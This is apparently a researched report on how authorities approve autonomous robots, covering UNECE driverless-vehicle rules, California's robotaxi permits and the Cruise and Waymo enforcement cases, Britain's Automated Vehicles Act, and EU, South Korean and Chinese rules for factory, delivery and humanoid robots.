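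The regulation under the 1958 Agreement will very likely enter into force on about 30 January 2027, because the vote for it was unanimous. The treaty's members have six months to object from the official notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13 of the 62, object. The global technical regulation needs no such waiting period, but it has no force in any country until that country acts on it. Press reports gave differing dates for the rules to take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month from the vote, CLEPA expected late 2026 or early 2027, and an official quoted by AFP expected January 2027.

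Approval of a car's driving system won't automatically allow the car onto public roads without a driver. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the UNECE rules give countries a common basis for issuing their own approvals.

The first assessors may have to start without agreed guidance. The document explaining how to interpret the rules and what evidence to expect was still a draft in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 for its possible adoption, more than a month after the regulation is due to take effect.

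### Can makers argue their own case?

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company with the most to gain writes it. The maker chooses which hazards to consider, which tests to run and which results to present. Even an honest engineer whose job is to argue that the robot is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may never think to test it on damp leaves.

A safety case can miss fatal dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. The manufacturer, an independent adviser and the defence ministry were all involved,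 and none of them caught the error.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that only the maker is able to write them, because it knows its software far better than any official does. An authority that wrote its own pass/fail tests instead would be back to staging forty encounters. The UN rules also let officials challenge the maker by requiring demonstrations, audits or further tests. These powers help most when an official already doubts a particular claim. Smith's public comments seem better for hazards that neither the maker nor the officials have thought of.

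A harder problem is finding officials who can judge whether a simulator is credible, or whether a neural network's errors are as rare as the maker claims, because people with these skills earn more working for the makers. The UN regulation sets competence requirements for approval authorities. But when Switzerland asked whether these applied to an authority that only receives another country's approval, the British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it.

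This lets a few strong authorities serve everybody, so 62 countries don't each need a team of simulation experts. But a maker with a weak case can look for the most lenient authority, a risk shared by the single approval that the European Parliament proposed for robots. Richard Damm, who chairs the group behind the rules, told AFP that they were "not a compromise on safety". That may be true of the text, but safety will also depend heavily on the authorities that apply it.

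The lack of numerical thresholds makes an assessor's job harder. An assessor who finds a case unconvincing has no number to cite when the maker's lawyers ask why. A fixed requirement of 275 million miles would be worse, since it would shut out every newcomer. An authority could instead ask each maker to put its own numbers in its case, and then hold the maker to them. Suppose the delivery robot's maker claims that its robots will touch a pedestrian no more than once per 100,000 kilometres on average. If the claim were true, the chance of the robots touching five or more people in the first 100,000 kilometres would be about 1 in 270. If they did touch five, the authority would have good grounds to suspend the licence, even if it had never fully understood the software.

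## Permits for driverless vehicles

California's permits for driverless cars are probably the most developed licences for any autonomous robot. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants them in stages, and it has suspended one robotaxi company, Cruise, and restricted another, Waymo.

### Applying in California

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the three stages a company goes through to run robotaxis in California. The company tests its cars with a safety driver behind the wheel, then with nobody there, and finally offers them to the public. The cars must drive themselves for 50,000 miles in each testing stage. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per stage, while heavy lorries need 500,000.

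The rules adopted in April 2026, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, list what the company must file for the final stage. The main items are:

- a description of its safety case, including evidence on the car's artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operation;
- the operational design domain, with a certificate that the cars can't drive themselves outside it;
- a list of conditions, such as fog or construction zones, in which the cars can't operate reliably, and an account of what they do when they meet one;
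- a certificate that the company designed the system to obey traffic law, except where safety requires otherwise;
- a certificate that each car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision;
- proof that the company can pay damages, such as an insurance policy.

The second item makes the limits of the permit a built-in constraint. If the DMV has approved a car only for San Francisco, the car should refuse to drive itself to Los Angeles, even if its passenger asks it to.

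The DMV may consult outside experts on the safety case. It approves the application if it concludes, based on the company's filings, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The permit doesn't expire, but the company has to apply again before it adds a new area, type of road or model of car, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The new application requires an updated safety case and, for most vehicles, another 25,000 test miles. A robotaxi company must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules didn't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

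Several permit conditions concern emergencies. Staff must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. A fire chief can also send the company a geofence around a burning building, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

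The company reports collisions as they happen, and its mileage and any times a car got stuck every quarter. Test fleets used to report every time the automation was switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records the objection that many of these events were routine, and under the new rules fleets report failures that affect the driving instead.

When officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in 2025, they couldn't write a ticket, because a ticket has to go to a licensed driver. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. Jacobs's *California just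 gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* quotes the DMV as saying that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer can't fix the problem. From 2028, another law will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### What 50,000 miles can reveal

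California is the only state that requires a fixed number of test miles. Sidley points out that this requirement is hard to reconcile with research such as RAND's estimate that proving a low death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles.

The 50,000-mile requirement is too short to measure even the risk of ordinary crashes. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles off the freeways, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. At that rate, a car would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A driverless car that crashed five times as often would average about one, and would still have a better than one in three chance of finishing the stage without a crash. The miles with a safety driver are even less useful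 for measuring crash risk, because the driver is there to prevent crashes.

The 50,000 miles are still useful for finding frequent faults. A car that gets stuck once every thousand miles would get stuck about fifty times over that distance, and the company has to report the previous year's incidents of this kind with its application. But for rare and serious failures, the DMV relies on the safety case before it grants a permit and on its power to suspend the permit afterwards.

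### The Cruise suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

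Pulling over normally puts a car in a safe state, whereas stopping dead in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here the car pulled over with a person underneath it. As with letting the lifting robot's arms go limp, the danger came from where the person was. California's current rules still require makers to describe how a car moves out of the traffic lanes after a failure, as far as practicable. That is reasonable, but an examiner should also ask how the car determines that it is free to move.

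Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated on Cruise's behalf, reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to play all of it and rely on it to show what had happened. A poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. The staff did not say that the car had dragged the woman, although more than a hundred Cruise employees already knew.

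On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, effective immediately. It said, among other reasons, that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, then recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, the federal regulator NHTSA fined it $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

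The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension was a much stronger penalty because it stopped the business at once and Cruise couldn't pay to end it. The staged permits also helped, because they let the DMV stop public rides without ending supervised testing.

The DMV needed Cruise's video to understand the collision, and for more than a week it didn't know the most important fact. It had also been slow to use its formal powers. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

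The 2026 rules address some of this. They add smaller penalties, such as limits on the number of cars, their hours or their roads, and let the DMV suspend a permit for misleading information in any submission. They also define unreasonable risk to include "exacerbating injury", which the dragging did. But companies still only have to record the period before a collision, and the dragging came afterwards. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the recorder rule doesn't require the company to have any. A requirement to keep images from after an event as well, as proposed for cars under the UN rules, would have suited this case better.

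### Barring Waymo from freeways

On 11 November 2026, the DMV imposed one of the smaller penalties on Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the robotaxis had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

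The California DMV's order barring Waymo from freeways leaves most of the company's service running. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo has more than a thousand robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, and that they can still use ordinary streets. Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. To end the ban, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order applies only in California, but Waymo withdrew from freeways in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

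It was the second attempt to fix the same problem. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software sometimes failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, so the fix had been accepted too soon.

The case also shows a weakness in the permit application. A company can tell the DMV that its cars don't operate in construction zones and program them to stay out, but this constraint fails if a car doesn't detect the cones, just as the lifting robot's filter fails if its camera misses a transparent tube. A geofence around a known construction site would be more reliable, as long as somebody told the company about the site in time.

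### Federal self-certification, and the school buses

California requires permits in addition to federal self-certification. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle once it is on the road and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle's launch in Austin, the Los Angeles Times reports.

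In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News. American drivers must stop for these signals because children may be crossing. By then the school district in Austin had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. In an earlier case in Atlanta, the car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus, according to NHTSA.

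In a recall of this kind, the company sends new software to the cars without bringing them to a garage. The update can reach every car quickly, but it comes only after the cars have broken the law in public, and its speed is little evidence that it works.

A permit might not have prevented the problem either. California asks a company to certify that it designed the system to comply with traffic law. Waymo could truthfully have certified this, because its engineers no doubt meant the cars to stop for school buses, even though making them do so reliably is much harder.

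Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and wrongly passes one in twenty. It would meet ten in 50,000 test miles and have a 60% chance of handling them all correctly. A fleet of 3,000 of these cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would meet 90 buses and pass four or five of them illegally every school day. An authority could find the fault much sooner by staging several hundred encounters on a test track, with buses at different angles and children stepping out late. A performance test seems better than a mileage requirement or a certificate for a duty this specific.

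The federal government may take over more of the states' role. In May 2026 Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would stop states from restricting the sale of automated driving systems if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. Sidley called its prospects uncertain and expected hard questions about how much authority the states would keep. The main risk is that a company would only have to write a safety case, whereas California also reviews it. If a state could no longer refuse or restrict a permit, its officials would have much less power to insist on better evidence.

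### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has chosen a national system in which driverless vehicles need approval before use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles used in that test must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The Act divides responsibility between two kinds of company. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle makes journeys with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator is responsible for running it. The authorities would hold the self-driving entity responsible if a robotaxi turned into a closed road because its software misread a sign, and the operator responsible if the robotaxi then blocked an ambulance because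 nobody at the control centre responded. In California the manufacturer is responsible for both, which is simpler but less useful to a regulator when a taxi company runs cars that another company built.

The British law also imposes what its drafters called a duty of candour. A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false information about safety or withholds information they are entitled to, and senior people can be personally liable. The penalties are heavier if someone later dies or is seriously injured. Executives who showed officials a video but kept quiet about the worst part of it would risk personal liability as well as the company's permit. A company can't disclose facts it has failed to notice, so the Act also provides independent inspectors, who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame.

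In June 2025 the government said it would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, there is no evidence yet whether the full scheme works better than California's.

### Do robotaxis crash less?

Teoh and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, is the best independent evidence. It covers Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million miles, the cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. The study compares them with everyone who drove in the same urban areas in the same years, a total of about 222 billion miles. The figures for both groups exclude freeways.

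| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

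Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, or 60% lower at the cautious end of the interval. The figures for cyclists are based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. Nobody died in the 64 crashes, but at the human rate the cars would have had only about one fatal crash. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of no deaths.

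Other studies have had similar results, though Waymo took part in several of them. One compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than with human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance.

Teoh and colleagues had to make some difficult judgements about which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, because robotaxi companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would not. Three researchers decided by reading the crash descriptions. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved an empty robotaxi, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) tried to separate this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on several companies' driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes,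 28% of robotaxi crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for robotaxis with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. The model may have misread some descriptions, but Jang thought its answers reflected the companies' framing of the crashes. The Cruise case gives regulators good reason to ask for the sensor data as well.

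This evidence is encouraging about Waymo's cars on city streets, but it can't show that licensing made them safer. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix, in a state that doesn't require a fixed number of test miles. Under California's rules, it was 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles, so the low San Francisco figure isn't evidence that permits do harm. Traffic and human crash rates differ too much between cities to isolate the effect of licensing. Even if they didn't, comparing states wouldn't settle the matter, because a software improvement that Waymo made to satisfy California could also protect people in Phoenix.

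The results also leave out the companies that licensing is most needed to catch. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the others don't publish enough mileage. They counted 41 police-reportable crashes among Cruise's driverless cars but couldn't say whether that was high or low for the distance driven. A low crash rate can also hide a particular fault, such as illegally passing school buses, if it hasn't caused a crash. The study doesn't cover freeway driving, so it has no bearing on the reason for the November ban.

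California's new reports should help fill the gap in mileage data. Every company with a deployment permit must now tell the DMV each quarter how far its cars have driven autonomously, so the department can calculate each company's crash rate, even if the company prefers not to publish it.

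## Approval of factory, delivery and humanoid robots

The European Union, South Korea and China regulate robots other than cars differently. European law lets most makers declare their own machines safe. South Korea certifies outdoor robots before they may use pavements. China has introduced identity codes for humanoid robots, plans a standard for how they treat people, and requires licences to export certain legged robots.

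| Rule | Robots covered | Constraints named | Who checks | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Most machinery, autonomous or not | Set zone or obstacle detection, supervisor's controls, limits on tasks and movement | Usually the maker, but an independent body for some safety functions that learn | No lawful sale |
| South Korea's safety certification | Outdoor mobile robots | Limits on speed and weight | The certifying body | No use of pavements |
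| China's identity code, 2026 | Humanoids | None on behaviour | A platform led by a standards committee | Officially no sale, but the legal basis is doubtful |
| China's planned ethics standard | Humanoids | Self-identification, consent to intimate contact, a switch for the emotional mode | Not settled | Nothing yet |
| China's export licences, from 29 December 2026 | Certain high-performance robots with legs | None | The commerce ministry | No export |

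The European and Korean rules limit what a robot can do, and China's ethics standard would too. The identity code only makes a robot traceable, and the export licences are for state security.

### What European law requires of a robot

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, covers "machinery" and doesn't use "robot" as a legal term. Machinery roughly means linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system that doesn't rely directly on human or animal effort (Mahler, 2024, *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*). Almost every robot meets that definition, as does an arm that a worker steers remotely by joystick, though ISO's vocabulary doesn't count such an arm as a robot. The Regulation therefore avoids most of the argument about how autonomous a machine must be before the law applies.

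It does not cover weapons, seagoing vessels, some vehicles and household appliances, or machines for amusement parks and nuclear facilities. A robot sold as medical equipment may also have to comply with medical device law.

The Regulation sets the requirements a machine must meet and leaves the technical solution to the maker. Most makers will follow a harmonised technical standard. Under European law, the authorities presume that a machine built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker can choose another solution, but it then cannot rely on this presumption and must show that the solution is safe.

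Some of the new requirements apply to "autonomous mobile machinery", such as robot trolleys that carry medicines between a hospital's pharmacy and its wards. Each trolley must either stay in a set zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the maker's risk assessment. Mahler suggests a zone for robots that stay in the pharmacy or laboratory wings, where there are few patients and the staff know how to work around robots. A trolley that uses the public corridors would need to detect people.

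The zone is much easier to test, because an examiner only has to send the trolley towards the boundary from different directions. But it protects people only if they stay out of it. If visitors often take a short cut through the pharmacy wing, the maker should fit obstacle detection there too.

The trolleys also need a supervisory function so that a person can monitor them remotely. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the European association of farm machinery makers, says that the robot must send information and alerts to the supervisor, who can stop and restart it. According to Mahler, the supervisor can also move a machine to a safe state, but must be able to see enough of the area, either directly or through equipment such as cameras.

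The Regulation doesn't specify when someone must watch the machines, or how many one person may supervise. Suppose each trolley sends an alert every two hours and each alert takes three minutes to deal with. Fifty trolleys would send 25 alerts an hour, which is 75 minutes of work, so a single supervisor would keep falling further behind. The hospital could therefore run the trolleys unsafely even if every one met the design requirement. Mahler expects other rules, standards or the maker's instructions to determine staffing.

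A maker's risk assessment must cover psychological stress as well as physical contact, since a tall machine could frighten a confused patient without touching her. Robots with some autonomy must also respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and tell their operators what they are about to do and why. For example, a robot trolley could give way to a man on crutches and show "turning left to avoid a bed" on the supervisor's screen.

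### Robots that learn after sale

A robotic hospital trolley that learns faster routes might start going through the children's ward, a route its maker never assessed. The Regulation calls this self-evolving behaviour. It requires the maker to ensure that the robot stays within its defined "task and movement space" and that people can correct it if it does something dangerous.

This constraint is sensible, but Mahler points out that the hospital, rather than the maker, often decides where a robot works, and may change that decision every week. The hospital may also add an arm so that the trolley can open doors, which gives the robot new tasks and new ways to hurt someone. The maker could fix outer limits, such as a top speed, a maximum load and a list of permitted types of room, and let the hospital choose routes within them. Anything outside those limits, including the arm, would need a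 new assessment.

The robot must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year. This is a modest version of the black box that the European Parliament wanted in 2017. But the Regulation requires the data only so that the maker can prove compliance when an authority makes a justified request. A patient injured by a trolley may need to use another law to get the data. If she takes eighteen months to sue and nobody has asked for a copy, the data may no longer exist.

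### Why a CE mark is usually the maker's own declaration

A CE mark on a machine means that it meets European Union requirements and may be sold throughout the Union. The manufacturer applies the mark, usually without any outside examination.

EU-OSHA's outline of the Regulation calls the simplest procedure "internal production control". The maker assesses the risks, compiles the technical file, controls its own production and signs a declaration. The other procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated for the purpose. The body can examine the design, approve the maker's whole quality system, or check a single machine.

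The Regulation reserves special procedures for listed categories of machinery. For robots, the most important category is safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body must assess these, whether the function is in a separate safety component or embedded in the machine. Mahler's example is an emergency stop that uses machine learning.

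Whether a maker can approve a robot alone therefore depends on what the learning software does. If a trolley plans its route with a neural network, but a conventional laser scanner and a separate safety controller stop it before it hits anyone, its maker can approve it alone unless it falls into another listed category. If the trolley instead relies on a learning vision system to detect people and stop, a notified body has to examine that system.

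Requiring an outside examination, which takes time and money, gives makers a good reason to keep learning software out of the safety channel. It could also discourage a better device. A scanner at ankle height can't detect an arm hanging over the side of a bed, while a learned vision system might. The best design may use both, with the maker relying on the scanner for approval and treating the camera as an extra.

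The wording is also ambiguous about software that learned before sale but no longer changes. A maker could argue that a frozen person detector doesn't evolve and so doesn't need assessment by a notified body. Mahler notes that the Regulation doesn't define how behaviour evolves. The maker's reading may fit the wording, but it would leave a serious gap, because a frozen detector can also miss a patient. A standard or official guidance should settle this before the first trolley with such a detector reaches a hospital.

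The same problem is harder for humanoids, because the software that keeps one balanced is part of how it stops safely. If that software uses machine learning and continues to adapt, it seems to be in the category that a notified body must assess. That body would then have to judge the kind of software for which the Siemens researchers could not establish a failure rate.

A CE mark still has legal consequences. The maker has to produce its file if an authority asks, and a false declaration can be costly. But the woman's daughter couldn't conclude from a CE mark on the lifting robot that anyone outside the company had tested the arms.

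### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act originally applied to some robots alongside the Machinery Regulation. If a robot's safety function used AI and machinery law required a notified body to assess it, the function also counted as high-risk AI, and the maker had to comply with both laws.

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both required a way for people to oversee the system, but their record-keeping rules differed. The Act required automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months, while the Regulation required data on safety-related decisions, kept for a year. A trolley maker might therefore have needed two sets of records about the same near miss.

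According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the AI Act's technical obligations for AI in machinery by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the Act. The Omnibus, a regulation signed on 8 July, took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026).

The Machinery Regulation still requires the notified body's examination, but the AI Act's separate requirements for the same safety function no longer apply directly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the Commission may instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation.

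This should spare makers some duplicate paperwork, and it partly addresses the complaint that robots faced confusing, overlapping laws. How much it weakens protection will depend on how soon and how fully the Commission uses its new power. Until then, the trolley maker mainly has to meet the Machinery Regulation's own, broader requirements on learning systems.

The AI Act's rules on particular uses of software probably still apply to robots. Mahler gives the example of software that recognises employees' emotions at work, which the Act prohibits whether it runs on a laptop or a robot. The Machinery Regulation protects health and safety but not fundamental rights in general, so a trolley that spied on nurses could still meet its safety requirements.

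### South Korea's certification for pavements

A European maker can sell a delivery robot with a CE mark, but the mark doesn't determine whether the robot may use public pavements. In South Korea, an outdoor mobile robot needs a safety certification, which includes tests and limits on speed and weight, before it can use pavements.

Speed and weight belong together because both determine how much energy the robot has when it hits someone. In an invented example, a 60-kilogram robot moves at 6 kilometres per hour, or 1.67 metres per second:

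**½ × 60 × 1.67² = about 83 joules**

At 12 kilometres per hour, the same robot has about 333 joules of kinetic energy. A 240-kilogram robot has that much at 6 kilometres per hour and would have to slow to 3 to reduce it to 83 joules. A single speed limit for all robots would therefore be too lax for heavy ones or too strict for light ones. An authority should also weigh the robot fully loaded, since 40 kilograms of groceries would raise the first robot's energy by two-thirds.

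Weight and speed limits are easy to check, but a light, slow robot can still block a dropped kerb, so pavement certification should also test how the robot behaves around people.

### China's 29-character identity code

China began with tracing. In May 2026, a standards committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a permanent identity code. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), from the state news agency, describes the code's four parts:

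| Part | Length |
|---|---|
| Country | 2 |
| Company | 4 |
| Product model | 6 |
| Serial number | 17 |
| **Total** | **29** |

The code comes with a standard that covers the robot's whole life. Makers must control quality throughout production and recall robots that share a defect, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot. 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, another Xinhua report, adds that a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation, must retest the robot, and must link the new part to the robot's code. A robot's data must be erased before it is recycled.

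Like any register, the code makes recalls easier, but it doesn't strengthen a weak knee joint or keep a robot away from a toddler it might fall on. Retesting a robot after a repair is closer to a safety check, but its value depends on what the test covers.

The code should also help establish fault after an accident. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, told 周 that without a reliable chain of data it is hard to tell whether the user or the product was at fault. This problem of proof weakens liability as a deterrent.

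The records behind the code may reveal much more than the code itself. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* quotes a commentary by Six Degrees of Robotics, according to which the monitoring extends to maintenance logs and live data on joint wear, batteries and accuracy. It is useful to know that a joint is worn, but if a humanoid helped a woman at home, live data from its joints could also show when she got up and how often she needed help at night. Biometric Update doubts that other countries would accept a scheme that gave the Chinese state continuous access to robots on their territory. A better design would keep most of this data on the robot and release it only after an accident or for a repair.

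### Does the identity code bind in law?

Xinhua's English report makes the code sound like a licence. It says the standard enforces a strict "no code, no market access" rule, and that everyone who sells or deploys a humanoid in China must register it. But the report doesn't name a law that gives the committee this power, or a penalty for selling a robot without a code.

In China, as elsewhere, a standard doesn't automatically have the force of law, so the ministry's committee could write "must" into a specification that companies were legally free to ignore. Under a draft of China's rules on industry standards, *行业标准管理办法（征求意见稿）* (2023), such standards are recommendations and may not impose licensing or registration requirements. If the humanoid specification is an industry standard and the final rules kept that wording, the specification couldn't ban sales by itself, but it may belong to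 another class of standard.

The scheme also seems to have spread by persuasion. 周 reported in June that members of a network of 20 cities and more than 30 leading companies had signed agreements to promote it, and that the key remaining step was large-scale implementation. Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026) said that every humanoid would need a code "in the future". According to humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*, which cites China Daily, official numbering would begin only after the release of national standards.

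By the launch, more than 100 companies had obtained codes for over 28,000 robots. The scheme probably left out many others. Chinese companies shipped about 14,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Biometric Update, and an official quoted by Global Times (2026) said China produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026.

On 6 November, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft interim measures on identity codes for all robots, including industrial and service robots. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) explains that the measures would require makers to follow a national standard for the codes. The standard is only a recommendation, but it would become binding in practice wherever an administrative rule required it. The consultation ran until 5 December, and the standard was also still a draft.

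In early December 2026, the 29-character code was most likely not legally binding on its own. Companies might still have found it hard to refuse, especially those selling to cities that had promised to promote the scheme. If the ministry adopts the November measures as drafted, China will have a binding register of robots.

### A plan for an ethics standard

China's most unusual proposal concerns how a humanoid treats the person it lives with. On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoids. The Xinhua reporters 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list its intended requirements. The main ones on behaviour are:

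- The robot keeps telling people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- The user must actively confirm any intimate physical contact.
- One touch turns off the robot's emotional mode.
- The robot does not offer excessive emotional companionship or encourage the user to become emotionally dependent on it.

Other requirements concern privacy. The robot would need the user's informed consent to handle data, and it would have to protect people automatically in private situations and encrypt biometric data such as face scans. It would also need a unique code that nobody can alter, so the identity code may become mandatory for humanoids this way too.

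The ministry asked whether to start a project to write the standard, and published an outline of the contents rather than a draft text. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* calls this "draft rules", but unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) states that it was a proposed project, not a finished standard or one in force. The consultation lasted only a week, from 3 to 9 December. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the plan allows 18 months to write each of nine standards, so even with a prompt start, the text would not be finished until about the middle of 2028.

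Some of these requirements would be fairly easy to test. An examiner can press the button for the emotional mode during a conversation and see whether the robot stops acting affectionate. Head Topics calls the button a "kill switch", which is misleading, because turning off the emotional mode shouldn't turn off the arms. If the lifting robot were a humanoid, the woman should be able to turn off its emotional mode while it is lifting her without being dropped.

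Self-identification is also testable, once the standard specifies how the robot must do it. A small label would satisfy the wording of the rule but wouldn't help someone with dementia who thinks the robot is her son. A spoken reminder every minute would be unbearable. A visible light, combined with a spoken answer whenever someone asks, would probably work better than either.

Consent is harder, at least for a care robot. The lifting robot has to put its arms under the woman's back and thighs, and a robot that washed her would touch her more intimately. The standard will have to specify whether she must confirm every lift or can agree once for the whole morning, and who decides if she can't. The consent rule also needs a safe state. If she withdraws her consent halfway through a lift, the robot has to lower her onto the nearest safe surface before it releases her.

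The ban on encouraging dependence is as hard to test as "The robot shall not harm anyone". A woman who talks to her robot for four hours a day might be dependent on it or might just enjoy the conversation. The standard could instead forbid particular acts, such as begging her to stay when she says goodbye or sulking after she phones a friend. A laboratory could then stage several hundred varied goodbyes and count how often the robot begged.

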